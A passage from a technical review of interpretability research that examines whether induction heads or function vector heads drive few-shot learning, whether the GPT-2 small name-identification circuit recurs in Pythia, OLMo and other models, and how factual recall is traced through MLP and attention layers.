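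This correlation can confound ablation experiments. Suppose a head ranks high on both scores but contributes to few-shot learning only through the function vector. Ablating the top induction heads also removes this head, so accuracy falls and induction appears to be responsible. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations twice. In the second version, which they call ablation with exclusion, they left the top 2% of function vector heads intact when ablating induction heads, and vice versa. In both versions, they mean-ablated 1% to 20% of all heads and compared the result with ablating random heads.

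Without exclusion, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier papers had found, but less than removing function vector heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads in models above one billion parameters. Removing function vector heads still caused a large drop. The gap between the effects of removing induction heads and function vector heads was near zero at 70 million parameters and widened as models grew.

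In models above 345 million parameters, by contrast, removing induction heads reduced token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as model size increased. In the smallest models, removing either type had little more effect than removing random heads.

The two measures test different abilities, which explains most of this. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, and an induction head can copy them from where they appeared earlier. A document has introduced more of them by the 500th token than by the 50th, so there is more to copy. But in a few-shot prompt for antonyms, the right answer usually isn't in the prompt. The model has to work out from the examples that it should give opposites, and then produce one it learned in training.

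The function vector score selects heads by their causal effect on few-shot prompts, whereas the induction score selects them by their attention on random tokens. This gives function vector heads an advantage on a few-shot test, even when selection and testing use separate tasks. The trend with model size is also less consistent than the ablations suggest, because function vector scores didn't rise steadily with size. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that differences in architecture may explain the very low scores in Llama 2 7B. Todd and colleagues got working function vectors from Llama 2, so low scores for single heads don't rule out a strong joint effect.

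The heads' importance for few-shot learning changed with model size while their induction scores barely changed, which is a problem for the argument from continuity.

### How heads change during training

The same study tracked the Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising as function vector heads developed.

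Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores grew. No head moved in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a precursor that the function vector mechanism replaces, or that these heads may do both jobs, with induction taking up less of their attention over time. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that function vector heads with low induction scores are important on their own, and the first doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had a high induction score.

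If induction is a necessary first stage, preventing it should delay or block few-shot learning. Researchers can test this by changing the training.

### Suppressing and adding copying during training

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text, one normally and one with a method called Hapax. Under Hapax, whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the same context, the second token of the repeated pair didn't count towards the training loss. The model still processed those tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. The rule excluded 31.7% of all tokens from the loss, which is also the share of ordinary text that an induction head could in principle help predict.

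At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at copying random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't alone explain the gap. After 5,000 steps, a control model with the same number of tokens dropped at random scored 93.5% on this test, against 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

The Hapax model was still largely capable of few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that require the model to produce an answer instead of copying one, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% accuracy and the Hapax model averaged 19.5%. Excluding prompts whose examples happened to include the right answer lowered the ordinary model's accuracy to 15.1% and raised the Hapax model's to 22.1%. Copying an answer from the examples is always a mistake on the remaining prompts, which may explain why the model that copies less did better. Both models acquired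 few-shot ability at about the same point in training, and function vector heads still formed and mattered in the Hapax model.

The experiment also showed that the standard token-loss difference mostly measures copying. By this measure, the ordinary model showed the familiar sudden jump, while the Hapax model seemed to get worse during training. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the jump disappeared from the ordinary model too.

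These results are evidence against the idea that few-shot learning needs the abrupt appearance of strong induction heads. Few-shot learning may still need some induction, because Hapax weakened the heads without eliminating them. One of the model's 128 heads still had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the token they attended to. The accuracies are low in absolute terms. The main comparison uses one random seed, but two more seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

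Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short random sequences and their repeats into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. The proportion started high and fell to zero by the end of training, and total computation was the same as for models trained on natural text alone. In the two smaller sizes, the added sequences made induction heads appear in earlier layers than with natural text alone. At one billion parameters, the natural-text model had the earlier and stronger induction peaks. The added sequences brought no consistent gain in performance at any size. Scores on standard few-shot benchmarks were almost identical, and the largest natural-text model was clearly better on a set of simple function tasks taken mostly from Todd and colleagues.

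Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer cut the one-billion-parameter natural-text model's score on the function tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4% for random heads. The same ablation lowered the scores of the models with added copying by 8.7% to 14.5%. Sabry and Belz conclude that the added copying made induction more visible without making the models depend on it more. The 19.5% drop doesn't necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because the ablation didn't exclude function vector heads, and several of the tasks involve picking an item from a list in the prompt, which is close to copying.

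Copying seems to help early in training. *What Survives the Reset* compared a model that had already had some training on natural language with one that started from random weights. After 10 million words of main training, the first model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 45% lower, but after 300 million words it was only 1% lower. Transplanting just the induction circuit into a random model reproduced about 80% of the benefit at 30 million words. So the circuit can speed up learning without much effect on the perplexity a model reaches after long training.

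### Where ablating induction heads does hurt

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Crosbie and Shutova. They ablated the top 1% and top 3% of heads by prefix-matching score in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and compared this with ablating random heads in the same layers. In one task, the model sees four-letter sequences labeled "Foo" if two letters alternate, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they don't. The table gives accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would score 50%.

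| Heads ablated | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% by induction score | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Random 1% | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% by induction score | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Random 3% | 79.7% | 84.1% |

Other letter and word patterns gave similar results, and the effect also appeared in ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, ablating 1% of induction heads removed 63.8% of the benefit the model got from examples, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%.

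A second experiment left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, such as the labels after each colon. In Llama-3-8B, this did about as much damage as ablating the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it usually did more. This is good evidence that the attention pattern matters, rather than some unrelated function of the same heads.

Crosbie and Shutova's experiment doesn't settle whether the heads are doing induction or carrying a function vector. They didn't exclude function vector heads, which also get their information by attending to the answers in the examples, so blocking that attention would disable both mechanisms. The choice of tasks also matters, because all of them are classification tasks in which the correct label is already in the prompt, often several times. Once the model has matched the new case to the right examples,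 it can answer by copying. Many of the tasks in Yin and Steinhardt's study require an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. Crosbie and Shutova note that targeted ablation cannot show whether induction is the only mechanism involved.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Induction heads may matter for choosing among labels in the prompt but not for producing a translation or an antonym. A direct test would repeat the classification experiments with exclusion on models with 8 and 20 billion parameters.

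### Same size, different reliance

The most recent comparison shows that factors other than size also determine how much a model relies on induction. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three 36-layer models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary model with three billion parameters. The researchers "grew" the second from four layers to 36 during training by repeatedly duplicating layers from the middle. The third was "looped": it ran one block of eight layers twice in each pass, so it had only 28 distinct layers.

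The ablations with exclusion gave the same pattern as before in all three models. Removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads hurt token-loss difference more. But when the researchers ablated a larger share of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, duplicating layers had copied an early solution throughout the network, so 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

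Kapl and colleagues also measured how much ablation raised the loss at each position in the text. After the first few tokens, ablating function vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, while the increase from ablating induction heads kept growing as the text went on. Token-loss difference misses constant effects because the contribution of a component that helps equally at the 50th and the 500th token cancels out in the subtraction, however important the component is. In the ordinary model, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads for predicting tokens throughout the text, even though removing them changed the token-loss difference less.

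### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis included fuzzy induction, so evidence about literal copying tests only part of it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words or names instead of single tokens. A tokenizer might split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". A token-level induction head copies these one at a time. A head that copies the whole concept should already make the word's second token more likely just before the word begins. The researchers took each head's output from a prompt where the word had appeared earlier, patched it into a prompt where it hadn't, and measured the change in the second token's probability.

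Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B each had a set of concept induction heads that barely overlapped with their token induction heads. The concept heads attend to the end of the earlier word, where its meaning tends to accumulate, and are mostly in the early middle layers. In Llama-2-7B, ablating token heads ruined its copying of nonsense but left translation intact. Ablating concept heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms without affecting verbatim copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words with either set ablated. The other models behaved similarly, except that the effect of ablating token heads was less clear in Pythia.

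With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression instead of copying it exactly.

This supports the idea that something like fuzzy induction exists in models of this size. It goes against the suggestion that the same heads do the literal copying and the more abstract work, although a few heads do seem to do both. Some concept heads in OLMo-2-7B had high token-copying scores earlier in training, which resembles the change from induction heads to function vector heads, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia. Selecting heads by their scores on repeated random tokens would miss most concept heads, as well as heads that match abstract symbols instead of words.

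### What survives of the claim

The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning has gained support on its original measure, token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence for models with one to seven billion parameters, but ablations and changes to training now tie token-loss difference to copying in models of that size. These results don't establish that induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference in the largest models, since their lead over function vector heads narrowed as models grew.

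Large models contain induction heads, as small models do, but on tasks whose answers are missing from the prompt, these heads account for less of the behaviour than they do in small models. The popular claim that large models learn tasks from examples through induction heads does not hold for such tasks. For classification, where the labels are in the prompt, heads with high induction scores remain important in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, but it is unclear how much of their contribution is induction.

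All of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the largest ones. Todd and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 70B show that a function vector is enough to trigger a task in a model of that size. They did not ablate the model's induction heads, so the experiments don't show what it would lose without them.

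## The name-identification circuit outside GPT-2 small

An induction head is a single motif, so finding one in a large model doesn't show that a whole circuit carries over. The usual test case for a whole circuit is the one that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small, made up of seven types of attention head that depend on one another. It performs indirect object identification. A correct model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" (the indirect object, who receives the drink) and not "John" (the subject). A model can solve this by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one left over.

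GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 name-identification sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

### The circuit role by role

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They found 26 heads in total.

| Type of head | Acts at | Attends to | Contribution |
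|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Records that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal, using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Second "John" | Passes the signal on, which steers the name movers away from "John" |
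| Name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Copies the name, raising its logit |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Varies | Takes over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

At the second "John", an induction head would normally predict "went", the word that followed the first "John". In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction head's output as a pointer to the first "John".

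The four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) collect this information at the end of the sentence and change the queries of the name movers. They carry two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first appeared. Position matters more, with a weight of 2.31 compared with 0.99 for the name in a regression on the logit difference reported in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. Most of what the model passes forward is therefore closer to "ignore the second name in the sentence" than to "ignore John".

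The three name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's value and output matrices. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The label "name mover" describes only what these heads do on this task. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified heads from their weights alone. It confirmed that the name movers copy names but found that each one also implements many other relations.

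The two negative name movers make the correct name less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong. The team discovered the eight backup name movers by accident, when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. This self-repair complicates any later attempt to measure how much name movers matter.

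### How complete the original account is

The circuit alone reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference. A smaller version without the negative and backup name movers reproduces about 97%, but it is a worse description of the model. When the researchers removed more heads from both the smaller circuit and the full model, the full model often kept working while the smaller circuit failed.

Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest completeness test. The team searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model as differently as possible, and found sets for which the two differed by 3.09, nearly as much as the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several roles and had no obvious interpretation. The team also did not explain the MLP layers, although ablating all of them after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

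The account did correctly predict that if GPT-2 small relies on detecting repeated names, it should make more errors when "Mary" is repeated too. When an extra sentence repeated "Mary", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

Anyone looking for this circuit in another model is therefore comparing against a good but incomplete description. Something that seems new in a larger model may also exist in GPT-2 small and not have been found there yet.

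### GPT-2 medium and a second task

GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues briefly examined it and found that, as in the small model, only a few heads affected the logits directly. Some of these heads attended to neither name, which suggested a more complex mechanism.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path patching in full and reported that all the components of the original circuit were active in GPT-2 medium. The main difference was in the negative name mover heads. In GPT-2 small, these heads hurt performance by lowering the logit of the correct answer, "Mary". In GPT-2 medium, the one active head of this type attends only to the second "John" and helps by lowering the logit of "John", the wrong answer. This head had the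 largest direct effect of any head, and it is influenced by a mostly different set of heads than the ordinary name movers are.

The team then asked whether the model uses the same heads for other tasks. In their version of the Colored Objects task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

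The first and last steps of this task are much the same as in the name task. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the question repeats "pencil", and mover heads copy a colour to the output. In the middle step, "content gatherer" heads collect information about the object in question and direct the movers towards the right colour. The name task instead uses S-inhibition heads, which direct the movers away from the wrong name. Of the 32 most important heads for the colour task, 25 (78%) were also among the most important for the name task.

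Even unrelated tasks share some components, so Merullo and colleagues also traced a circuit for choosing a later year than the one given. It shared only about 17% of its components with the name circuit. The 78% overlap is therefore well above what an unrelated task would produce in the same model.

They also ran a more direct test. The S-inhibition heads were active during the colour task but spread their attention over all the colours, so they gave no useful signal. The researchers forced these three heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours:

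| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| S-inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

Applying the intervention requires knowing which colours are wrong, so it isn't a way to improve the model. The result for the negative mover is unsurprising, since that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The S-inhibition result is more informative. These heads act mainly through the movers, which attended less to the wrong colours after the intervention and contributed about three times as much to the right answer on average. The connection between the two types of head therefore works on inputs that don't involve names.

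GPT-2 medium also has many more heads that could fill the mover role than Merullo and colleagues identified. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* classified all of their mover heads as name copiers, along with 31 other heads. Counting every head that can copy a name would therefore greatly overstate the size of the circuit.

### The Pythia models

GPT-2 medium is still a small model from the same family. Tigges and colleagues studied a wider range of sizes in the Pythia models. They measured performance on the name task in models with up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in the five models from 70 million to 2.8 billion. They scored every connection with a fast gradient-based method and kept the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the model's performance.

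To find out whether the circuits worked the same way, the researchers first classified heads by function. For example, a name mover had to pass a copying test and affect the logit difference. They then used path patching to calculate a score for each of the algorithm's three steps. Each score is the effect of the expected heads divided by the effect of all heads that could influence that step.

| Step | Expected heads | Effect measured on |
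|---|---|---|
| Output | Name movers and copy-suppression heads | Logit difference |
| Steering | S-inhibition heads | Name movers |
| Detecting the repeat | Induction and duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads |

The output step scored above 70% and the other steps generally scored above 50% in all four models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The 70-million-parameter model has no score because it doesn't learn the task.

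Some details differed. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit used only induction heads to detect the repeated name, while the larger models' circuits also used duplicate-token heads. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of an earlier word that the model is already likely to predict, suppress "Mary" in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they helped overall by suppressing "John". GPT-2 medium showed the same reversal, so GPT-2 small may be the exception.

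The most striking evidence that the algorithm is stable comes from training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. By the end of training, at 300 billion tokens, it was one of the circuit's induction heads, and other heads were copying the names. The three scores stayed level through changes like this, but a researcher who identified the circuit by its head numbers would have concluded that the model had changed its method.

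Larger models usually had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the name circuit was 0.72, but that figure comes from only five models, and circuit size also fluctuated during training without a clear pattern. Tigges and colleagues found that the additional heads mostly took on existing roles and did not become more specialised.

High scores show that familiar types of head produce most of the behavior in the expected order, but not that each type contributes the same share in every model. The output score pools several types of head and counts the size of their effects regardless of direction, so it would stay high if copy-suppression heads replaced name movers as the main contributors. That would matter for the rest of the circuit, because only the name movers use the signal from the S-inhibition heads. To qualify for the repeat-detection step,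 a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score and had to pass a manual check.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They chose easy tasks, which may allow fewer solutions than harder ones, and studied only one model family. They also left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because of the compute required.

### Three models from different training pipelines

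Xu kept size roughly constant and varied almost everything else. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with different training data. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. All three give the right name a higher probability than the other name on more than 99% of prompts.

Xu looked for four types of head from the original circuit, selecting them by where they attended. For example, a name mover was a head that attended from the end of the sentence to "Mary" much more than to "John". Xu then mean-ablated each group and measured the change in accuracy, meaning how often the right name was the model's most likely next token.

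| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Top 5 name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Top 5 S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

As a control for the last two rows, Xu ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers, in ten separate draws. The average change in accuracy ranged from +3 to −11 points. The −17 for OLMo's name movers is less impressive given that ablating random heads there lowered accuracy by about 10 points. The largest drop in each column is well outside the random range and comes from a different type of head in each model: previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE.

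However, accuracy is a questionable measure for this task. OLMoE scores low because its top prediction is often a function word or punctuation mark, not because it confuses Mary with John, so an ablation can change accuracy without affecting the choice between the names. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads, by contrast, left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Wang and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues both used the logit difference, and by that measure these heads matter a great deal in OLMoE.

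Xu repeated the procedure on three more tasks: choosing a later year than the one given, continuing a series such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two cities a named person lives in. For each task, Xu selected five "task heads" that attend most strongly to the word the answer depends on. The table shows the main cause in each case and how much accuracy changed when Xu ablated it.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
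|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token (−82) | S-inhibition (−32) | Name movers (−18) |
| Later year | Task heads (−69) | Task heads (−1, but a smaller logit difference) | Previous-token (−6) |
| Next in series | Task heads (−38) | Task heads (−81) | Previous-token (−58) |
| Person's city | Task heads, after filtering (−16) | Previous-token (−32) | Previous-token (−38) |

In Pythia, the first five heads that Xu selected for the city task attended to the right city, but ablating them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt. After Xu excluded such heads, the next five contributed to the task.

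Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations share a main cause with a similar effect size. The last row is close to a counterexample, since previous-token heads are the main cause in both OLMo and OLMoE, with drops of 32 and 38 points. Previous-token heads are also the main cause in five of the twelve combinations. The −81 for OLMo is weak evidence for specialised heads, because all five ablated heads are in the first layer, where ablating five random heads caused an average drop of 58 points. The results still vary substantially across the grid, but less than Xu's summary suggests.

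Each model also comes from a single training run. In a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random seeds, and each run used different heads for the same retrieval task. Nobody has tested whether the main type of head also varies between runs at one billion parameters. If it does, some of the differences in the grid come from the random seed rather than from architecture or data.

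### Whether GPT-2 small can do the task

Xu reports that GPT-2 with 124 million parameters fails the name task, with 13% accuracy and a preference for the right name on only 57% of prompts, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, probably because they studied a different model, the original GPT-2 from OpenAI. The companion paper lists "GPT-2 124M" as a model built with nanoGPT, an open-source training program, and trained on a different collection of web text called FineWeb-10B.

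Other recent measurements agree with theirs. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that GPT-2 small answered with the right name on 79.7% of prompts, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes its performance as nearly perfect by logit difference, so the failure is almost certainly specific to the retrained copy.

Because of this mix-up, Xu treated small models as unable to serve as a check on this task. The study therefore lacks its best control, a test of whether the same selection and ablation procedure would recover the known circuit in the model where it was first found.

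### Whether the two studies conflict

Tigges and colleagues report that the algorithm recurs across model sizes, while Xu reports that the main cause changes from model to model. Differences between model families can't fully explain the disagreement, because Xu's Pythia 1B falls between two Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues tested, which have 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In those models, name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for over 70% of the direct effect on the answer. But when Xu ablated the name movers in Pythia 1B, accuracy went up.

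Much of the discrepancy probably arises because a head's direct effect differs from the damage caused by removing it. By Xu's test, name movers would barely count as a cause even in GPT-2 small, because backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. Pythia 1B shows signs of similar redundancy. Ablating its name movers and S-inhibition heads together caused a larger drop than ablating either group alone. Accuracy fell to 37.6%, and the logit difference went from 4.00 to −0.47, which means the model slightly preferred the wrong name.

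The importance of previous-token heads in Pythia 1B could also fit the original algorithm, where they act at the start of the chain. Removing an early component can ruin the answer even if the name movers still perform the last step. But previous-token heads are supposed to act through induction heads, and ablating those caused a drop of only one point. Xu's cutoff selected only three of the six induction heads that the companion paper lists for this model, so the other three or the duplicate-token heads may have supplied the signal. Alternatively, the previous-token heads may use a route that is missing from the original circuit. Xu favours something like this, arguing that the answer is already in the residual stream before the late heads act. Path patching between these heads would show which explanation is right, but Xu's study didn't include it.

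The two studies therefore mostly measure different things. Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm transfers, by checking that the known roles connect in the known order. Xu tested which type of head harms a model's performance most when removed, which depends on the specific circuit and its backups. Both found that the specific circuit changes. Their findings could still conflict on OLMo and OLMoE, which may use another algorithm, since nobody has traced the connections in those models. Applying the three path-patching scores to them would settle whether the findings conflict.

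### Larger models

There is little evidence on this task from models above three billion parameters. Venkatesh ablated heads in Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B to count how many mattered, but did not test their roles. *RelP* (2025) ran the task on Qwen2-7B, but only to check how closely a faster method approximates activation patching.

The largest model with a published test of the name circuit appears to be Llama-3-8B. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) searched for circuits in it automatically and measured their faithfulness on sentences that the model completed correctly. The study showed that the method can be applied to a model of that size, but did not establish whether the circuits contain name movers or S-inhibition heads. No study appears to have traced the connections between the name circuit's roles in a model above 2.8 billion parameters.

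## Factual recall across model sizes and families

When a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", the answer has to come from its weights, whereas in the name task it is already in the prompt. Much of this recall happens in the MLP layers, which the analysis of the name circuit mostly doesn't explain. Researchers developed the standard account of factual recall on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Both are far larger than GPT-2 small, so later studies have mainly tested whether the account holds for models from other developers.

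### From the subject to the answer

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "Eiffel Tower", so that the model lost the answer. They then restored the clean activity at one position and layer and measured how much more likely the answer became:

indirect effect = P(answer, noisy subject, one state restored) − P(answer, noisy subject)

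A second version, called severing, restores the same state but holds either the MLP layers or the attention layers at their noisy outputs. If most of the effect disappears, the restored information must have passed through those layers.

| Run (all numbers invented) | P("Paris") | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.80 | |
| Noise on "Eiffel Tower" | 0.05 | 0 |
| Noise, with the stream at "Tower" restored after one early layer | 0.35 | 0.30 |
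| The same, with MLP outputs at "Tower" kept noisy | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| The same, with attention outputs at "Tower" kept noisy | 0.32 | 0.27 |

In this example, severing the MLP layers removes 83% of the effect and severing attention removes 10%. Meng and colleagues found this kind of pattern at the last token of the subject, in MLP layers in the first half of the model. In 2023, Geva and colleagues traced the rest of the route by blocking attention between chosen positions. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the resulting account, which for the Eiffel Tower goes as follows.

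| Step | Position | Main components | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble the subject | "Tower" | Early heads | The stream at "Tower" also carries "Eiffel" |
| Enrich it | "Tower" | Early MLP layers | The stream gains attributes such as Paris, France and iron |
| Pass on the relation | "in" | Attention heads | The end of the prompt carries the information that a location should follow |
| Extract the attribute | "in" | Late heads | Heads attend to "Tower" and copy "Paris" to the output |

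The enrichment has to be broad because the representation at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. At "Tower", nothing yet indicates whether the sentence will be about the tower's city, height or builder.

### Several routes that add up

In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found that several independent mechanisms contribute to the answer, rather than the single chain the account describes. Some heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of many of its attributes, including ones the prompt doesn't ask about. Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, regardless of the subject. Some heads do both, and MLP layers also contribute. Each mechanism may be too weak or too unspecific to produce the answer alone.

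| Added to the logit (all numbers invented) | "Paris" | "France" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads attending to "Eiffel Tower" | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Heads attending to "is in" | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Sum | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The first route alone would favour "France" and the second would favour "Rome", but "Paris" wins because both support it.

This makes it harder to compare models. If two models have the same routes but rely on them to different degrees, a test that looks only for the most important component would make their mechanisms appear different. The routes also start in different places. Hochman and colleagues note that when the relation comes after the subject, as it does here, the model can also retrieve attributes at the relation and at the end of the prompt, using deeper attention and MLP layers, so some knowledge about the Eiffel Tower can enter the residual stream after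 "Tower".

### Why editing is a poor test of location

In 2023, Hase and colleagues compared the layers where causal tracing locates a fact with the layers where edits to that fact succeed, and found that the best layers to edit were often not the ones tracing identified. Meng and colleagues had built an editing method, ROME, on the assumption that the two would match. ROME alters one MLP layer so that the model completes a sentence with a new answer, such as "Rome". Its edits often worked, which had seemed to confirm that tracing showed where the fact was stored.

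An edit can succeed without altering the stored fact. The late heads extract whatever is in the residual stream at "Tower", so a layer that adds a strong enough signal for "Rome" can change the answer even if it contributed little to "Paris" before. Hochman and colleagues similarly propose that recall requires several successive changes to the subject's representation, and that an edit works if it intervenes at a necessary one. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares research on memory in brains and language models, likewise argues that a strong causal effect in tracing may reveal an important step in a distributed process rather than the place where the model stores the fact.

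Editing a fact in a model may not change its answers to questions that build on that fact. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also answer that the river running through the tower's city is the Tiber. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested edits on a benchmark of such questions, which take two to four steps. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 61.5% of the direct questions but got only 12.5% of the multi-step ones right. GPT-J scored 52.5% and 23.2%.

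Zhao and colleagues had better results when they traced the circuit for a multi-step question and updated only the components in it. Their method reached 49.0% on multi-step questions in GPT-2 XL, compared with 25.6% for a similar update applied to the full model. Tracing can therefore help with editing when it covers the whole computation, though this doesn't establish where the original fact was.

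### MLP layers or attention

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the original experiments on 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The models came from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families and from DeepSeek's R1 distillations, which are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. For each model, the team used 100 facts that the model already completed correctly.

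When the team restored one component at a time at the last subject token, early MLP layers had the largest effects in most GPT and Llama models, as expected. In the Qwen models and the distillations based on them, early attention layers also had large effects, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter versions the attention effects stood out more than the MLP effects. Severing layers gave different results. The table shows how much of the effect disappeared when the team severed the layers where it was most concentrated.

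| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Qwen, 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLP layers about as much as Llama does, and attention matters most in GPT-2 XL.

Choe and colleagues suspected that severing underestimates attention's role, because information can get around a blocked attention layer through other routes. They therefore ran a third test, taken from Geva and colleagues, in which they zeroed the attention or MLP output at the last subject token in five consecutive layers. They then took the model's 50 top-scoring tokens for the subject and counted how many were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about it. Zeroing early MLP output caused a large drop in this count in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. Zeroing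 early attention output also caused a large drop in the small Qwen model and its distillation. They concluded that Qwen models store a substantial part of their factual knowledge in early attention layers.

The evidence that early attention stores facts is weaker than the evidence that it matters for recall. Early heads in Qwen may instead carry the subject's identity to "Tower", and MLP layers may then use it to retrieve "Paris". In that case, restoring the heads' clean output would have a large effect because it would bring back the right subject. Severing the MLP layers would remove that effect because the retrieval would fail. Setting the heads' output to zero would also prevent retrieval, since the MLP layers would no longer receive the subject's full identity. This explanation fits all three results without attention storing any facts.

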